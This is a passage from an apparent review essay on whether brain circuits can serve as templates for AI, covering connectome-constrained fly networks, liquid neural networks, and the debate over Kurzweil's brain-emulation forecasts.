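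Gaps in knowledge could build up from one stage to the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers understand 80 percent of what each stage does and that these fractions multiply. They can then account for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent after two stages and 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, after five. Even 80 percent may be too high, given Olshausen's old estimate that 85 percent of V1 was unexplained. But the gaps don't have to compound, because an experimenter can sometimes record a later stage's inputs directly and skip the stages before it.

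Because the fly's optic lobe is built from repeated columns, Lappalainen and colleagues could model it with few unknown numbers. The cochlea is ordered by frequency, and V1 is laid out as a map of the visual scene. In the prefrontal cortex, neighbouring neurons often respond to quite different mixtures of features, so researchers learn less about one patch from studying the patch next to it. Repetition isn't enough on its own, since the cerebellum also has a repeated circuit and researchers still haven't settled what the whole region does.

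Researchers could train a network model of the fly's optic lobe because they knew that the circuit detects motion. For the prefrontal cortex, terms such as "cognitive control" name a family of tasks without specifying a calculation, so nobody could write the training target for a similar model. The lack of a precise description is partly a result of limited knowledge as well as a cause of it, because researchers can usually state a circuit's function precisely only after years of successful experiments.

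Researchers can study retinas in mice and monkeys, but only humans have language. Songbirds learn their songs by imitation, which helps to explain vocal learning but not grammar or meaning. In people, ordinary brain scans average over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and recordings from single cells come almost entirely from patients who need electrodes for medical reasons. The lack of animal counterparts is a milder problem for the prefrontal cortex, though anatomists disagree about whether mice have any counterpart to the parts of it that are most developed in primates.

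The fly's motion detectors have nearly the same wiring in every fly, so a map of one fly applies to others. What prefrontal neurons respond to depends far more on what the individual has learned. In 2001 David Freedman, Earl Miller and colleagues trained monkeys to sort computer-made blends of cats and dogs, and found prefrontal neurons that distinguished the two categories. After they retrained a monkey to divide the same pictures differently, its neurons reflected the new categories and no longer the old ones. A catalogue of what these neurons respond to would therefore reflect the animal's training as much as the general organization of its brain.

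A brain region can still serve as a template if its contents are learned. A fly learns its memories of smells, but the circuit that stores them is simple enough to copy. An engineer could also copy the prefrontal cortex's circuit if its learning rule were known, and the uniform-cortex hypothesis implies that studying sensory areas might reveal that rule.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered a deeper explanation in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He divided the mind into input systems, such as vision and speech perception, and central systems, which form beliefs and make plans. Input systems are modular. They work fast, deal with one kind of information, and are "encapsulated", meaning they can't draw on everything a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who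 has measured them.

Central systems lack this limit. Any fact might be relevant to any belief. A detective deciding whether the butler is guilty may need to consider train timetables, the chemistry of poisons or the weather. A belief's plausibility can also depend on how well it fits with everything else a person believes. Fodor concluded that cognitive science could explain input systems but had little prospect of explaining central ones. He also expected input systems to have dedicated brain structures and central systems to have much less specific wiring.

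The prefrontal cortex is hard to reach, and if he was right, a description of it would also be incomplete without a description of everything else the person knows.

Researchers understand the fly's compass better than most of the visual cortex, which shows that distance from the senses isn't the obstacle. But the compass doesn't refute Fodor, because it is encapsulated in much the way he described. It uses landmarks and signals about turning, and nothing else the fly may have learned has much bearing on which way it faces. This suggests that researchers can understand circuits far from the senses when only a few kinds of information affect them.

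Other evidence suggests that an animal's task can affect how its sensory areas respond. In 2004 Wu Li and colleagues trained monkeys on two tasks that used the same pattern of five lines. Neurons in V1 responded differently to an identical pattern depending on which lines the monkey had to compare.

In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for neural representations of expectations across the whole mouse brain. Mice turned a wheel to show whether a striped patch had appeared on the left or the right. Within each block of 20 to 100 trials, the patch was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, and the mice got no signal when a new block began. On trials with no visible patch, the mice still chose the rewarded side 58.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for a simulated observer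 that used the ideal estimate of the odds.

The team tried to read that estimate from neural activity recorded before the patch appeared. They succeeded in about 30 percent of 242 regions, or 24 percent in a stricter analysis that combined two kinds of recording. The successful regions included V1 and even the relay that supplies it. The signals appeared to flow from higher areas back to V1.

Fodor could accept much of this. He allowed feedback within an input system and denied only that the system has access to a person's general beliefs. The odds of left and right are a simple statistic of recent trials, far from a general belief. Some sensory areas also seem less open to outside information than others. Ishizu and colleagues found that the auditory cortex represented sounds in the same way whichever choice promised more reward. Still, the evidence counts against any model of V1 that takes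 only the picture as its input.

### Decisions across the brain

The same experiment with mice shows how widely activity related to a simple decision spreads through the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, made with 699 probes in 279 brain areas. The main analyses covered 62,857 clearly separated neurons in 201 of those areas. The laboratories, all part of the International Brain Laboratory, used the same task and methods so that results from different regions would be comparable.

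After the team controlled for related factors, only 0.5 percent of neurons distinguished a patch on the left from one on the right in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. About 4 percent signaled the mouse's coming choice in the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved. Some of the strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and those in many parts of the cortex were weaker. The team could also read the speed of the wheel from 81 percent of the areas, and could tell from nearly all of them whether the mouse had received a reward.

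Learning seems to produce some of this spread. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) found that after mice had learned to report changes in an ambiguous picture, small groups of neurons in most brain areas added up the evidence over time.

If these results carry over to harder decisions, an engineer who copied only the prefrontal cortex would copy one part of a much larger system. That fits Fodor's expectation that central processes aren't confined to one small region of the brain. But a signal in a region doesn't prove that the region helps to make the decision. Meshulam and colleagues note that experimenters have silenced regions with such signals and sometimes seen little change in behaviour. Activity just before a movement may also reflect preparation for it, or a copy of the command sent to other areas. Turning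 a wheel towards a patch is also very different from planning a journey, so the map provides little evidence about where or how brains reason.

### How the systems compare

The table below gives rough ratings of the systems on the six causes. "Partly" covers cases such as the cerebellum's function, which researchers can state for a conditioned blink but not for thought. The fly's compass and the cerebellum stand out because each gets different ratings on causes that usually go together. Each system with a "yes" for function has a working artificial counterpart, although engineers developed the one for dopamine before anyone had connected it to the brain.

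| System | Input under control | Few steps from the senses | Maps or repeated units | Function stated | Similar circuit in animals that researchers can study | Contents fixed by evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cochlea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fly motion detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fly smell circuit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
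| V1 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Inferotemporal cortex | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cerebellum | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Fly compass | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dopamine reward signal | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Hippocampus and grid cells | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Prefrontal cortex | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

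## Whole wiring diagrams used as artificial networks

Nobody can state what the prefrontal cortex computes, but in principle an engineer can copy wiring without knowing what it computes. She could take the connections of a complete nervous system, train their strengths, and see what the resulting network can do. Several groups have recently tried this with the fruit fly. Two much smaller systems show how much a wiring diagram leaves unspecified.

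### Limits seen in the worm and the lobster

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues tested how well the map predicts the flow of signals. They used light to switch on one neuron at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from the map's predictions. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) cites this mismatch as one reason to doubt that wiring alone determines function. Part of the mismatch comes from neuropeptides, chemicals that can carry signals from a neuron to cells it shares no synapse with.

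The lobster's stomach has an even smaller circuit, in which about 30 neurons drive the muscles that grind and filter food. Physiologists worked out its connections decades ago by recording from pairs of cells. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit that produces one of the stomach's rhythms. All the versions had the same connections but differed in synapse strengths and cell properties. About 2 percent produced a rhythm within the range measured in real lobsters, and these versions could differ greatly from one another. Researchers therefore couldn't tell from a map of the connections alone which version a particular lobster has. They also still can't fully explain how the real circuit keeps its rhythm steady as temperature and chemical modulation change.

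### What liquid networks took from the worm

The best-known AI system with a link to the worm doesn't use its wiring map. Ramin Hasani studied the worm's neurons as a graduate student, then joined Daniela Rus at MIT to develop what they call liquid neural networks. According to Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better*, the team wrote equations that mimic how a worm's neurons respond to changing input. In the original version, each unit's activity x follows

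dx/dt = −x/τ + f · (A − x)

Here τ is the time the unit takes to settle when it has no input, A is the level towards which input pulls it, and f is a learned function that grows with the strength of the input. Because f multiplies x, the input changes the unit's speed as well as its target. The settling time becomes τ / (1 + τf). If τ is 1 second and f rises from 0 to 9 per second, the unit settles ten times faster. Real synapses have a similar effect, because opening more channels in a membrane lets its voltage change more quickly.

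In this equation, the weights inside f stay fixed after training and only the speed of the response adapts to the input, although Science News describes liquid networks as changing their parameters while they run. Some versions also arrange their units in a rough sequence borrowed from the worm, from sensory neurons through intermediate ones to motor neurons, but connect them at random. Liquid networks therefore copy the behaviour of a single neuron, while the network as a whole is only loosely inspired by the worm's.

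The method has worked well in small controllers. In 2023 the team trained six networks to fly a drone towards objects in a wood, then tested them after moving one object, a red chair, to a patio and a lawn. A liquid network with 34 units and about 12,000 parameters beat a standard one with about 250,000 parameters. Liquid AI, the company that Rus and Hasani co-founded, has since moved into language models. Its LFM2 models of 2025 combine short convolutions with the attention used in transformers, and keep little of the design taken from the worm.

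### From a fly's connectome to a trainable network

The fruit fly maps are far larger. The map by Dorkenwald and colleagues covers 139,255 neurons in the brain of one female. A newer map, MaleCNS, covers 166,700 neurons in one male and includes the nerve cord, which is roughly the fly's spinal cord. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the project released the data in June 2026 and published its paper that September. Hobbyists soon used simulations of the MaleCNS map to play Doom and trade Bitcoin. As with the gesture-controlled drone, a person chose the inputs and outputs, so these demonstrations show little about the wiring.

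Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used MaleCNS more carefully. They created one unit for each neuron and allowed a connection between two units only where the fly has one. That gave 25.6 million connections, fewer than one in a thousand of those possible. Training can change a connection's strength but can't add a new one. At each step, every unit updates its activity:

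hᵢ(new) = (1 − α) · hᵢ(old) + α · tanh(uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · hⱼ(old))

Here hᵢ is the activity of unit i, uᵢ is its input from the task, if any, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j, which is zero wherever the fly has no connection. The constant α, which was 0.5, sets how much of the old activity carries over. The function tanh maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. Each w is a learned number divided by the square root of the number of connections that unit i receives, so that heavily connected units don't get stuck at the maximum.

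Suppose a unit has four incoming connections and two of them come from units with an activity of 0.8. If the learned numbers for those two connections are 2 and 0.5, the total is (2 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.8) / √4 = 1, and tanh(1) is about 0.76. If the unit's activity was 0.2, it then becomes 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.76 = 0.48.

Cho and colleagues trained only these strengths. They fixed in advance which units receive the task's input and which give the answer. Many other projects also train these input and output interfaces, and a trained interface can account for much of the performance. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, point out that with learned interfaces even a worm's connectome can make a simulated fly walk.

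### Why the comparison network decides the result

Good performance alone doesn't show that the fly's wiring helped, because a network with 25 million adjustable strengths can learn many things however it is wired. Testing whether the wiring helped requires a comparison with other networks, and the choice of those networks determines what better performance would show.

| Comparison network | What it shares with the real wiring | What a win for the real wiring would show |
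|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Number of neurons and connections | Something about the wiring helps, perhaps only that some neurons have far more connections than others |
| Degree-preserving rewire | Also each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | It matters which neurons connect to which |
| Rewire that keeps distances | Also the lengths of the connections | The pattern helps among networks with equally short connections |
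| Standard AI network | The task and the training budget | The wiring is useful to an engineer |

A program makes a degree-preserving rewire by picking two connections at random, say A to B and C to D, and swapping their ends to give A to D and C to B. After enough swaps, hardly any of the original connections remain.

Whether a connectome outperforms rewired versions of itself can depend on how the connections are rewired. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) fed pictures through a model of the fly's eye into its connectome and trained the connection strengths to tell circles from stars. The real wiring was right 64 percent of the time, while networks with freely rewired connections reached 70 percent. The real wiring outperformed only rewired networks that also kept the distances between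 connected neurons.

That result makes sense for a fly, since long fibres use energy and are hard to grow. In software, a long connection takes no more computation than a short one, so an engineer would choose the shuffled version. The test may also have favoured shortcuts, because signals had only three steps to get from the eye to the output. In the freely rewired networks, nearly every neuron was active by the second step.

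Whether the wiring seems important also depends on what the experimenter measures. Guan and colleagues simulated the leg circuits of two male flies with fixed synapse counts and compared each with six families of rewired networks. Many of the rewired networks produced a stronger rhythm than the real ones, so a study that measured only rhythm would have concluded that the wiring was unimportant. But walking also requires opposing muscles to take turns. On a score for this alternation, the real circuits reached 0.31 and 0.17, while no rewired network exceeded 0.14 for the first fly or 0.08 for the second. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit its opponent through an intermediate cell. When the team exchanged inputs between opposing groups, the alternation disappeared, even in versions where the strength of each motor neuron's input hardly changed.

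### Addition and a small language

Cho and colleagues applied the fly's wiring to tasks much further from its natural uses. The first was to add two whole numbers with a total of at most 100. There are 5,151 such sums. The network trained on 3,584 of them and was tested on 792 others. Sums that differed only in order, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, were always in the same set. After 64 updates, the network chose one of 101 possible answers.

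With the fly's wiring, the network answered an average of 92.8 percent of the test sums correctly, compared with 67.9 percent when it was randomly rewired but each neuron kept its number of connections. The four runs with the real wiring ranged from 78.8 to 99.1 percent, and even the worst beat the best of the eight rewired runs, which scored 72.5 percent. The rewired networks' wrong answers were usually close, and their average error across all sums was 0.4.

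The second task used a 100-word vocabulary and simulated sensations in the fly's legs. A scene might consist of strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front leg. These signals went to the 2,837 sensory neurons that detect such sensations in a real fly, and the network learned to describe the sensations in order. The test used pairs of sensations that had never occurred together in training.

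Each test item contained a scene, the same scene in reverse order, and a description of each. To pass, the network had to rate both correct pairings of scene and description above both wrong ones. Four ratings can be ranked in 24 orders, four of which put the correct pairings in the top two places, so random ratings would pass 16.7 percent of items. The fly's wiring passed 61.6 percent, and the rewired versions passed 44.2 percent.

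Those averages cover four choices of which units receive words and which give answers. The real wiring scored higher than the rewires with all four. Its lead was 26 points for the choice that the team had used while developing the method, and between 12 and 16 points for the other three. Some of the larger lead may therefore come from tuning. For the original choice, the team also trained 20 independent rewires. The real wiring scored 71.4 percent, the highest of the 21 networks, and the best rewire scored 58.9. If the real wiring were no better than a typical rewire, it would finish first about one time in 21.

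The network did use its simulated senses. When the team gave it the sensations from a different scene, its score on a subset of items fell from 60.9 to 19.3 percent. However, it handled some features of a scene much better than others. In another test, the team changed one feature and checked whether the network's preferred description changed to match. It did so 59 percent of the time for duration and 46 percent for strength, but only 27 percent for order and 4 percent for speed. Random ratings would pass 25 percent of the time, while a network that preferred the same description for every scene would score zero, so speed probably had almost no effect on this network's ratings.

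The model also left out most of the fly's biology. It used synapse counts only to decide whether a connection exists, and it ignored whether each synapse excites or inhibits. Training could therefore make one unit excite some targets and inhibit others, which few real neurons do. The model also omitted transmitters, delays and the cells' own dynamics, so whatever helped must lie in the pattern of connections.

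One candidate is two-way connection. In the fly, 29.9 percent of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5 percent in the rewires. Such loops can keep a signal going, which would help a network remember the first number or sensation while it deals with the second. The rewires also let sensory signals reach the output units in fewer steps, 1.4 on average compared with 2.6 in the fly. A rewire that preserved the two-way connections would show how much they matter. Guan and colleagues did run such a control on one of their two leg circuits, and the real wiring still coordinated the muscles better.

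### An advantage that disappeared

An earlier study, *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion. Nalin Dhiman trained Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's motion circuit to report the direction of a moving edge. At first the fly's wiring looked much better than a random graph, with an error of 0.51 after five training steps, compared with 0.70 for the random graph.

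That comparison was unfair in two ways. Both networks started from parameters already trained on the fly's wiring, and the random graph did not preserve each neuron's number of connections. When Dhiman started both from the same untrained parameters, the difference in error shrank to 0.002, slightly in the random graph's favour. The real wiring still had somewhat lower overall activity, but that difference also disappeared when the comparison network was a random rewiring that preserved each neuron's number of connections.

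The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| | Dhiman | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Motion circuit, 45,669 neurons | Brain and nerve cord, 166,700 neurons |
| Learned numbers in the network | 734 | 25.6 million |
| Training | 5 or 10 steps | Up to 100 passes through the sums, or 4 million symbols of text |
| Swaps per connection | About 0.17 | 5 |
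| Connections left in place | At least two-thirds | About 0.6 percent |

Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network of about 1.5 million connections. Each swap moves two connections, so at most 500,000, or about one-third, could have changed. The resulting network kept at least two-thirds of the fly's connections, so it may also have kept most of whatever makes them useful.

The short training is a bigger problem. With equal starting points, the fly's wiring did no better than even the completely random graph, which suggests that neither network had learned enough for its wiring to matter. The size of the errors also suggests too little learning. The network had to output two numbers, the cosine and sine of the edge's direction, and the errors after five steps were about 0.52. If the program averages the squared error over the two numbers, as is usual, a network that always answered zero would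 have an error of 0.5.

Dhiman shows convincingly that an unfair start can create an apparent advantage for biological wiring, and that anyone who reports such an advantage should rule this out. The study provides little evidence about fully trained networks, and Dhiman lists the short training and partial rewiring as limitations. Cho and colleagues avoided both unfair comparisons, and their result is good evidence that the fly's pattern of connections helps this kind of network learn these two tasks. However, the result comes from the nervous system of one fly, and no other group has yet reported the same experiment on another connectome.

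### Steering a simulated fly

Controlling a body is closer to what the fly's nervous system evolved to do. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlyGM, a controller built from the female brain map. It receives 1,253 numbers describing the simulated fly's body and surroundings, passes signals along the brain's connections, and sets 59 controls for the legs and other body parts. It first learned to imitate an existing controller, then improved through reinforcement learning.

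In the hardest turning test, FlyGM's heading was off by 8.3 degrees on average. A degree-preserving rewire was off by 13.6 degrees, a conventional network by 13.9, and a random graph by 125. But FlyGM used the fly's synapse counts and a sign for each connection, while every connection in the rewire had the same strength. Without the counts and signs, FlyGM's error rose to 11.0 degrees. About half of its lead over the rewire therefore came from the pattern of connections, and the rest from the counts and signs.

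Some of those signs were probably wrong, because Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory. It is usually inhibitory inside the fly's nervous system, and Guan and colleagues, like earlier whole-brain modellers, treated it that way. FlyGM's trained parts may have compensated for the errors.

Minnick and colleagues simulated 172,433 spiking neurons from a third map, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a female fly. They trained nothing and took every parameter from an earlier published model. Two fixed rules connected the simulation to a body. Smells and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of leg motor neurons set the gait. The simulated fly found its way round obstacles to 95 percent of the smell sources in nine arenas. It reached 18 percent when the wiring was shuffled while each neuron kept its number of connections, and a random walk reached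 about 7 percent. When the team replayed the successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, the fly reached only 2 percent, so the original success depended on reacting to what it sensed.

This is the strongest case for the fly's exact wiring, because no training could have made up for a bad design. It also shows the limits of a connectome. Only seven of 15 pathways with known functions passed the tests the team had set in advance. The neuron that triggers an escape jump failed to activate its muscle until the researchers added an electrical synapse by hand. In a real fly, a smell activates 5 to 10 percent of Kenyon cells, the cells that form the smell's tag, but in the simulation it activated 68 percent. To fix this, the team had to reduce one class of synapse to about 15 percent of its apparent strength. The software that predicts transmitters had also labelled a well-known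 inhibitory neuron as excitatory.

### Robots and reservoirs

The fly-based robot navigator of Wang and Chen, which kept working without its cameras, now has a successor. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, added a laser range finder and fed its 32 beams into the 37 neurons that sense vibration of the bristles on a fly's head. They compared it with two standard image networks and with a "small-world" network, in which most connections are local and a few are long shortcuts. All four had the range finder, and the table gives the percentage of simulated trips that reached the goal:

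| Condition | Fly wiring | Small-world | MobileNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras on | 96.6 | 88.8 | 86.6 | 85.2 |
| Left camera off | 73.4 | 71.0 | 85.4 | 59.2 |
| Both cameras off | 64.6 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 44.6 |
| Unfamiliar surfaces | 58.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The fly network also needed about a third as many arithmetic operations per step as MobileNet. However, the researchers trained each network only once, and the amount of training varied between them. They also retrained the original navigator without a range finder. It reached the goal on 53 percent of trips with no vision and 29 percent with unfamiliar surfaces, compared with about 44 and 42 percent in the original paper. If retraining and a new test procedure can shift a score by 9 to 13 points, the smaller gaps in the table may mean little. The gap on unfamiliar surfaces is too large to explain this way, but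 a small-world network isn't a degree-preserving rewire, so the result doesn't show that the fly's particular connections are responsible.

Reservoir computing takes less computation to test wiring because training adjusts only a final weighted sum of the units' activity. The connections within the network, called a reservoir, keep fixed strengths. Results depend heavily on how the units mix and hold past inputs, so researchers often use reservoirs to predict sequences.

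Evidence is mixed on whether connectome reservoirs outperform random ones. *The Whale That Outswam Evolution* (Guragain, 2026) cites work in which biological connectomes beat random reservoirs on several tasks. Cho and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison that found little difference, and a 2026 study by McAllister and colleagues in which small pieces of the fly's connectome performed about as well as random networks. However, the fly pieces did more with the same total connection strength and coped better with lost neurons and altered settings. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) describes another study, in which reservoirs with the fly's wiring could handle several tasks at once over a wider range of settings than random ones. The paper's own experiments with the worm's connectome found a trade-off between peak performance and tolerance of different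 settings. According to *Connectome-to-Function* (2026), most of this research tests only the original connectome or simple rewired versions of it, so it can't identify which features of the wiring matter.

Real wiring doesn't always outperform the alternatives, even at the job it evolved for. Senge's tests of the smell circuit were one example, and the compass is another. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes a network with the compass's real connections that learned to hold a heading. Its typical error was 1.7 degrees, which beat 24 of 30 rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of connections, but that could be luck. All 30 rewired versions were better at keeping track of turns. In that test, every shift neuron received the turning signal in the same way, whereas in the fly the left and right halves receive different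 signals, so the set-up may have hidden the real wiring's advantage.

### Beating a shuffled brain and beating ordinary AI

When a connectome outperforms rewired copies of itself, something about how its connections are arranged is useful for the task. This is a finding about brains, and it could help engineers if someone identifies the useful feature. But the connectome could beat every rewired copy and still do much worse than a standard network, which is what an engineer would otherwise use.

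That gap can be large for addition. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic with remainders, and it eventually answered almost every unseen problem correctly. The fly network has about 60 times as many parameters and averaged 92.8 percent accuracy on sums up to 100. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the amount of training differ, but it gives no reason to expect fly wiring to improve a calculator or a language model.

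Cho and colleagues did compare the fly network with a more conventional one, made of 5,058 units that all connect to each other. It had the same number of connections as the fly network but 33 times fewer units, and it passed only 8.7 percent of the language items. Random ratings would pass 16.7 percent, so this network had failed to learn the task, and the paper reports no separate tuning for it. A transformer of similar size, with settings chosen to suit it, would be a much better test.

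FlyGM steered better than a conventional network, but it had learned its first movements by imitating one, and it needs more time and memory for each step. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* reports a closer result in image recognition. Its network, FlyVision, copies the fly's separate ON and OFF pathways and its feedback loops, but not individual connections. It classified 66.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 69.3 percent for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network from 2015. FlyVision had about a third as many parameters but needed four times as much arithmetic, so it would suit a device that is short of memory better than one that is short of time or power.

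Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026) took even less from the map in *FlyCNS*, using only one ratio from a fly connectome, which compares how varied the pathways up to the brain are with those down from it. They built a controller for a simulated four-legged robot in which each leg has its own small network that exchanges messages with a central one. They used the ratio to nudge the controller towards sending about 55 percent of its messages upwards and 45 percent downwards. When the robot could send only a quarter of the usual messages, it scored 0.88 for following commands, compared with 0.44 to 0.84 for two other ways of rationing messages. Because the ratio is so close to even, the fly data helped only if a 50:50 split would do noticeably worse.

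## Whether success with sensory circuits predicts progress on cognitive tasks

For decades, people have argued that engineers who can copy the brain's circuits for seeing and hearing will soon copy its circuits for thought, and that thinking machines will follow. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Engineers have built good working versions of several sensory circuits.
2. Those circuits are a fair sample of the brain, so the same methods will work on the rest of it.
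3. Computers are, or soon will be, powerful enough to run a copy of the whole brain.
4. The parts of the cortex that reason use the same learning algorithm as the parts that see and hear.
5. AI needs copies of the brain's cognitive circuits in order to do cognitive tasks.

If all five premises hold, quick success with sensory circuits predicts progress on cognitive tasks. Engineers have built useful versions of the retina, the cochlea and the fly's motion detector, but the other premises are much less certain.

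The argument also treats three predictions as one: that engineers will copy the brain's cognitive circuits, that AI will do cognitive tasks, and that AI can't do those tasks without copied circuits. By December 2026, AI was doing many cognitive tasks very well, and nobody had copied a brain circuit for reasoning. AI therefore didn't need copied circuits for those tasks, whether or not engineers eventually make them.

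### Kurzweil's two dozen regions

The best-known version of the argument comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he described Lloyd Watts's computer model of about 15 regions of the human auditory system. According to Kurzweil, the model performed much like people on hearing tests and could pick out a voice at one location despite background noise. He thought it conservative to expect a detailed model of the whole brain within 25 years, or by 2027.

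Kurzweil (2006) said that about two dozen brain regions had very detailed models. Besides Watts's model, he cited a simulated cerebellum that learned skills much as people do. He inferred that once scientists have good data on a region, they can describe it mathematically fairly quickly. In an interview in Computerwoche, he expected accurate simulations of every region by the late 2020s. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, he told O'Keefe (2013) that a functioning artificial brain would arrive in 2029.

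Two dozen regions are a poor sample of the brain as Kurzweil himself describes it. In 2002 he said that it has hundreds of regions, each with different neurons, connections and principles of operation. If so, success with one region is weak evidence about another. Watts's 15 regions also seem to make up most of the two dozen, and all 15 are part of the auditory system. Most are in the brainstem and midbrain, only a few synapses from the ear, although Kurzweil later called them regions of the auditory cortex.

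Researchers also tend to start with regions that are easy to study, so early progress is a misleading guide to how long the rest will take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain has 300 regions, of which 30 are easy and take a team one year each, while the other 270 take 20 years each. A forecaster extrapolating from the first 24 easy regions would expect the remaining 276 to take 276 team-years, but they would take 6 + 270 × 20 = 5,406.

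Counting neurons instead of regions would be even more misleading. A model of the cerebellum's repeated circuit would then cover more than half of the brain, even though researchers still can't say what the cerebellum contributes to thought.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2027 is almost certainly wrong. Fellous and colleagues think a coarse model of the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is feasible within five years. They put a primate model ten years away and a working model of the human brain twenty years away. A Stanford project aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain sooner, using scans that scientists will collect over the next five years, but The Transmitter reports doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful. Because such scans average over huge numbers of neurons, a model trained on them could imitate the brain's overall activity without containing its circuits.

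Long-range forecasts in this field deserve caution, whether optimistic or pessimistic. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited a set of 2014 essays by planners of large neuroscience projects. One lesson he drew is that people are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially.

### The genome and the complexity brake

Another reason for Kurzweil's optimism is that the genome is small, so he thinks the brain design it specifies must be fairly simple. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs of two bits each, or about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to 50 million bytes. If half of that concerns the brain, the design takes up 25 million bytes, which he equated with a million lines of code.

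In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers attacks this calculation on the grounds that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and rules for when to make them, not a plan of the brain. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, and a program that started from the genome would have to simulate that whole process. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control cell growth. Biologists could not infer its role from its sequence, so they had to alter one protein at a time and measure the effect on the others.

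Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive a brain from the genome. He had used the genome only to put a limit on how complicated the brain's design can be.

This answers Myers, but it also gives up most of what the forecast needed, because a limit on complexity isn't a method of discovery. Kurzweil's favourite comparison, the Mandelbrot set, is a good example. It is an endlessly detailed picture, and a program can draw it by repeating one short step,

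z → z² + c

for each point c and marking the points where z stays small. The formula is tiny, but someone who had only the picture would struggle to find it. Neuroscientists are in a similar position. They can see the finished brain and they have the genome, but they don't know most of the steps in between. One gap has narrowed since Myers wrote. He listed protein folding as an unsolved first step, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it for single proteins. A protein's shape still doesn't reveal everything it does in a growing brain.

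Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who later funded a large brain research institute, made a broader objection in 2011 with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, which they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the brain's structure is getting harder to understand as we learn more, because every closer look reveals more variation. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy because the programmer also needs to know how the parts work together.

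Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in his own 2005 book. His main answer was again that the genome is far too small to specify trillions of separately designed connections, so the brain must repeat a limited number of designs many times. This is a fair reply to the claim that every circuit is unique. The retina, the cerebellum and the fly's optic lobe do repeat their circuits, but knowing that a design repeats isn't enough to work out what it does.

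Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, gave Allen a different answer. He argued that nobody has to understand the brain, because a sufficiently detailed scan could be run as a simulation and would think even if nobody knew how. He may be right in principle, but nobody has yet turned the worm's wiring map into a convincing simulation of the worm, and without understanding how the nervous system works, it's hard to know which of the map's missing details matter.

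Allen and Greaves have been closer to the truth than Kurzweil about copying brains, but their argument was much weaker as a forecast about AI. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises it as a case against human-level AI by 2045. The necessary software would have to come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. The brain's complexity is an obstacle only to understanding or duplicating it, and most of AI's later progress came from building from scratch.

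### Estimating the brain's computing power from the retina

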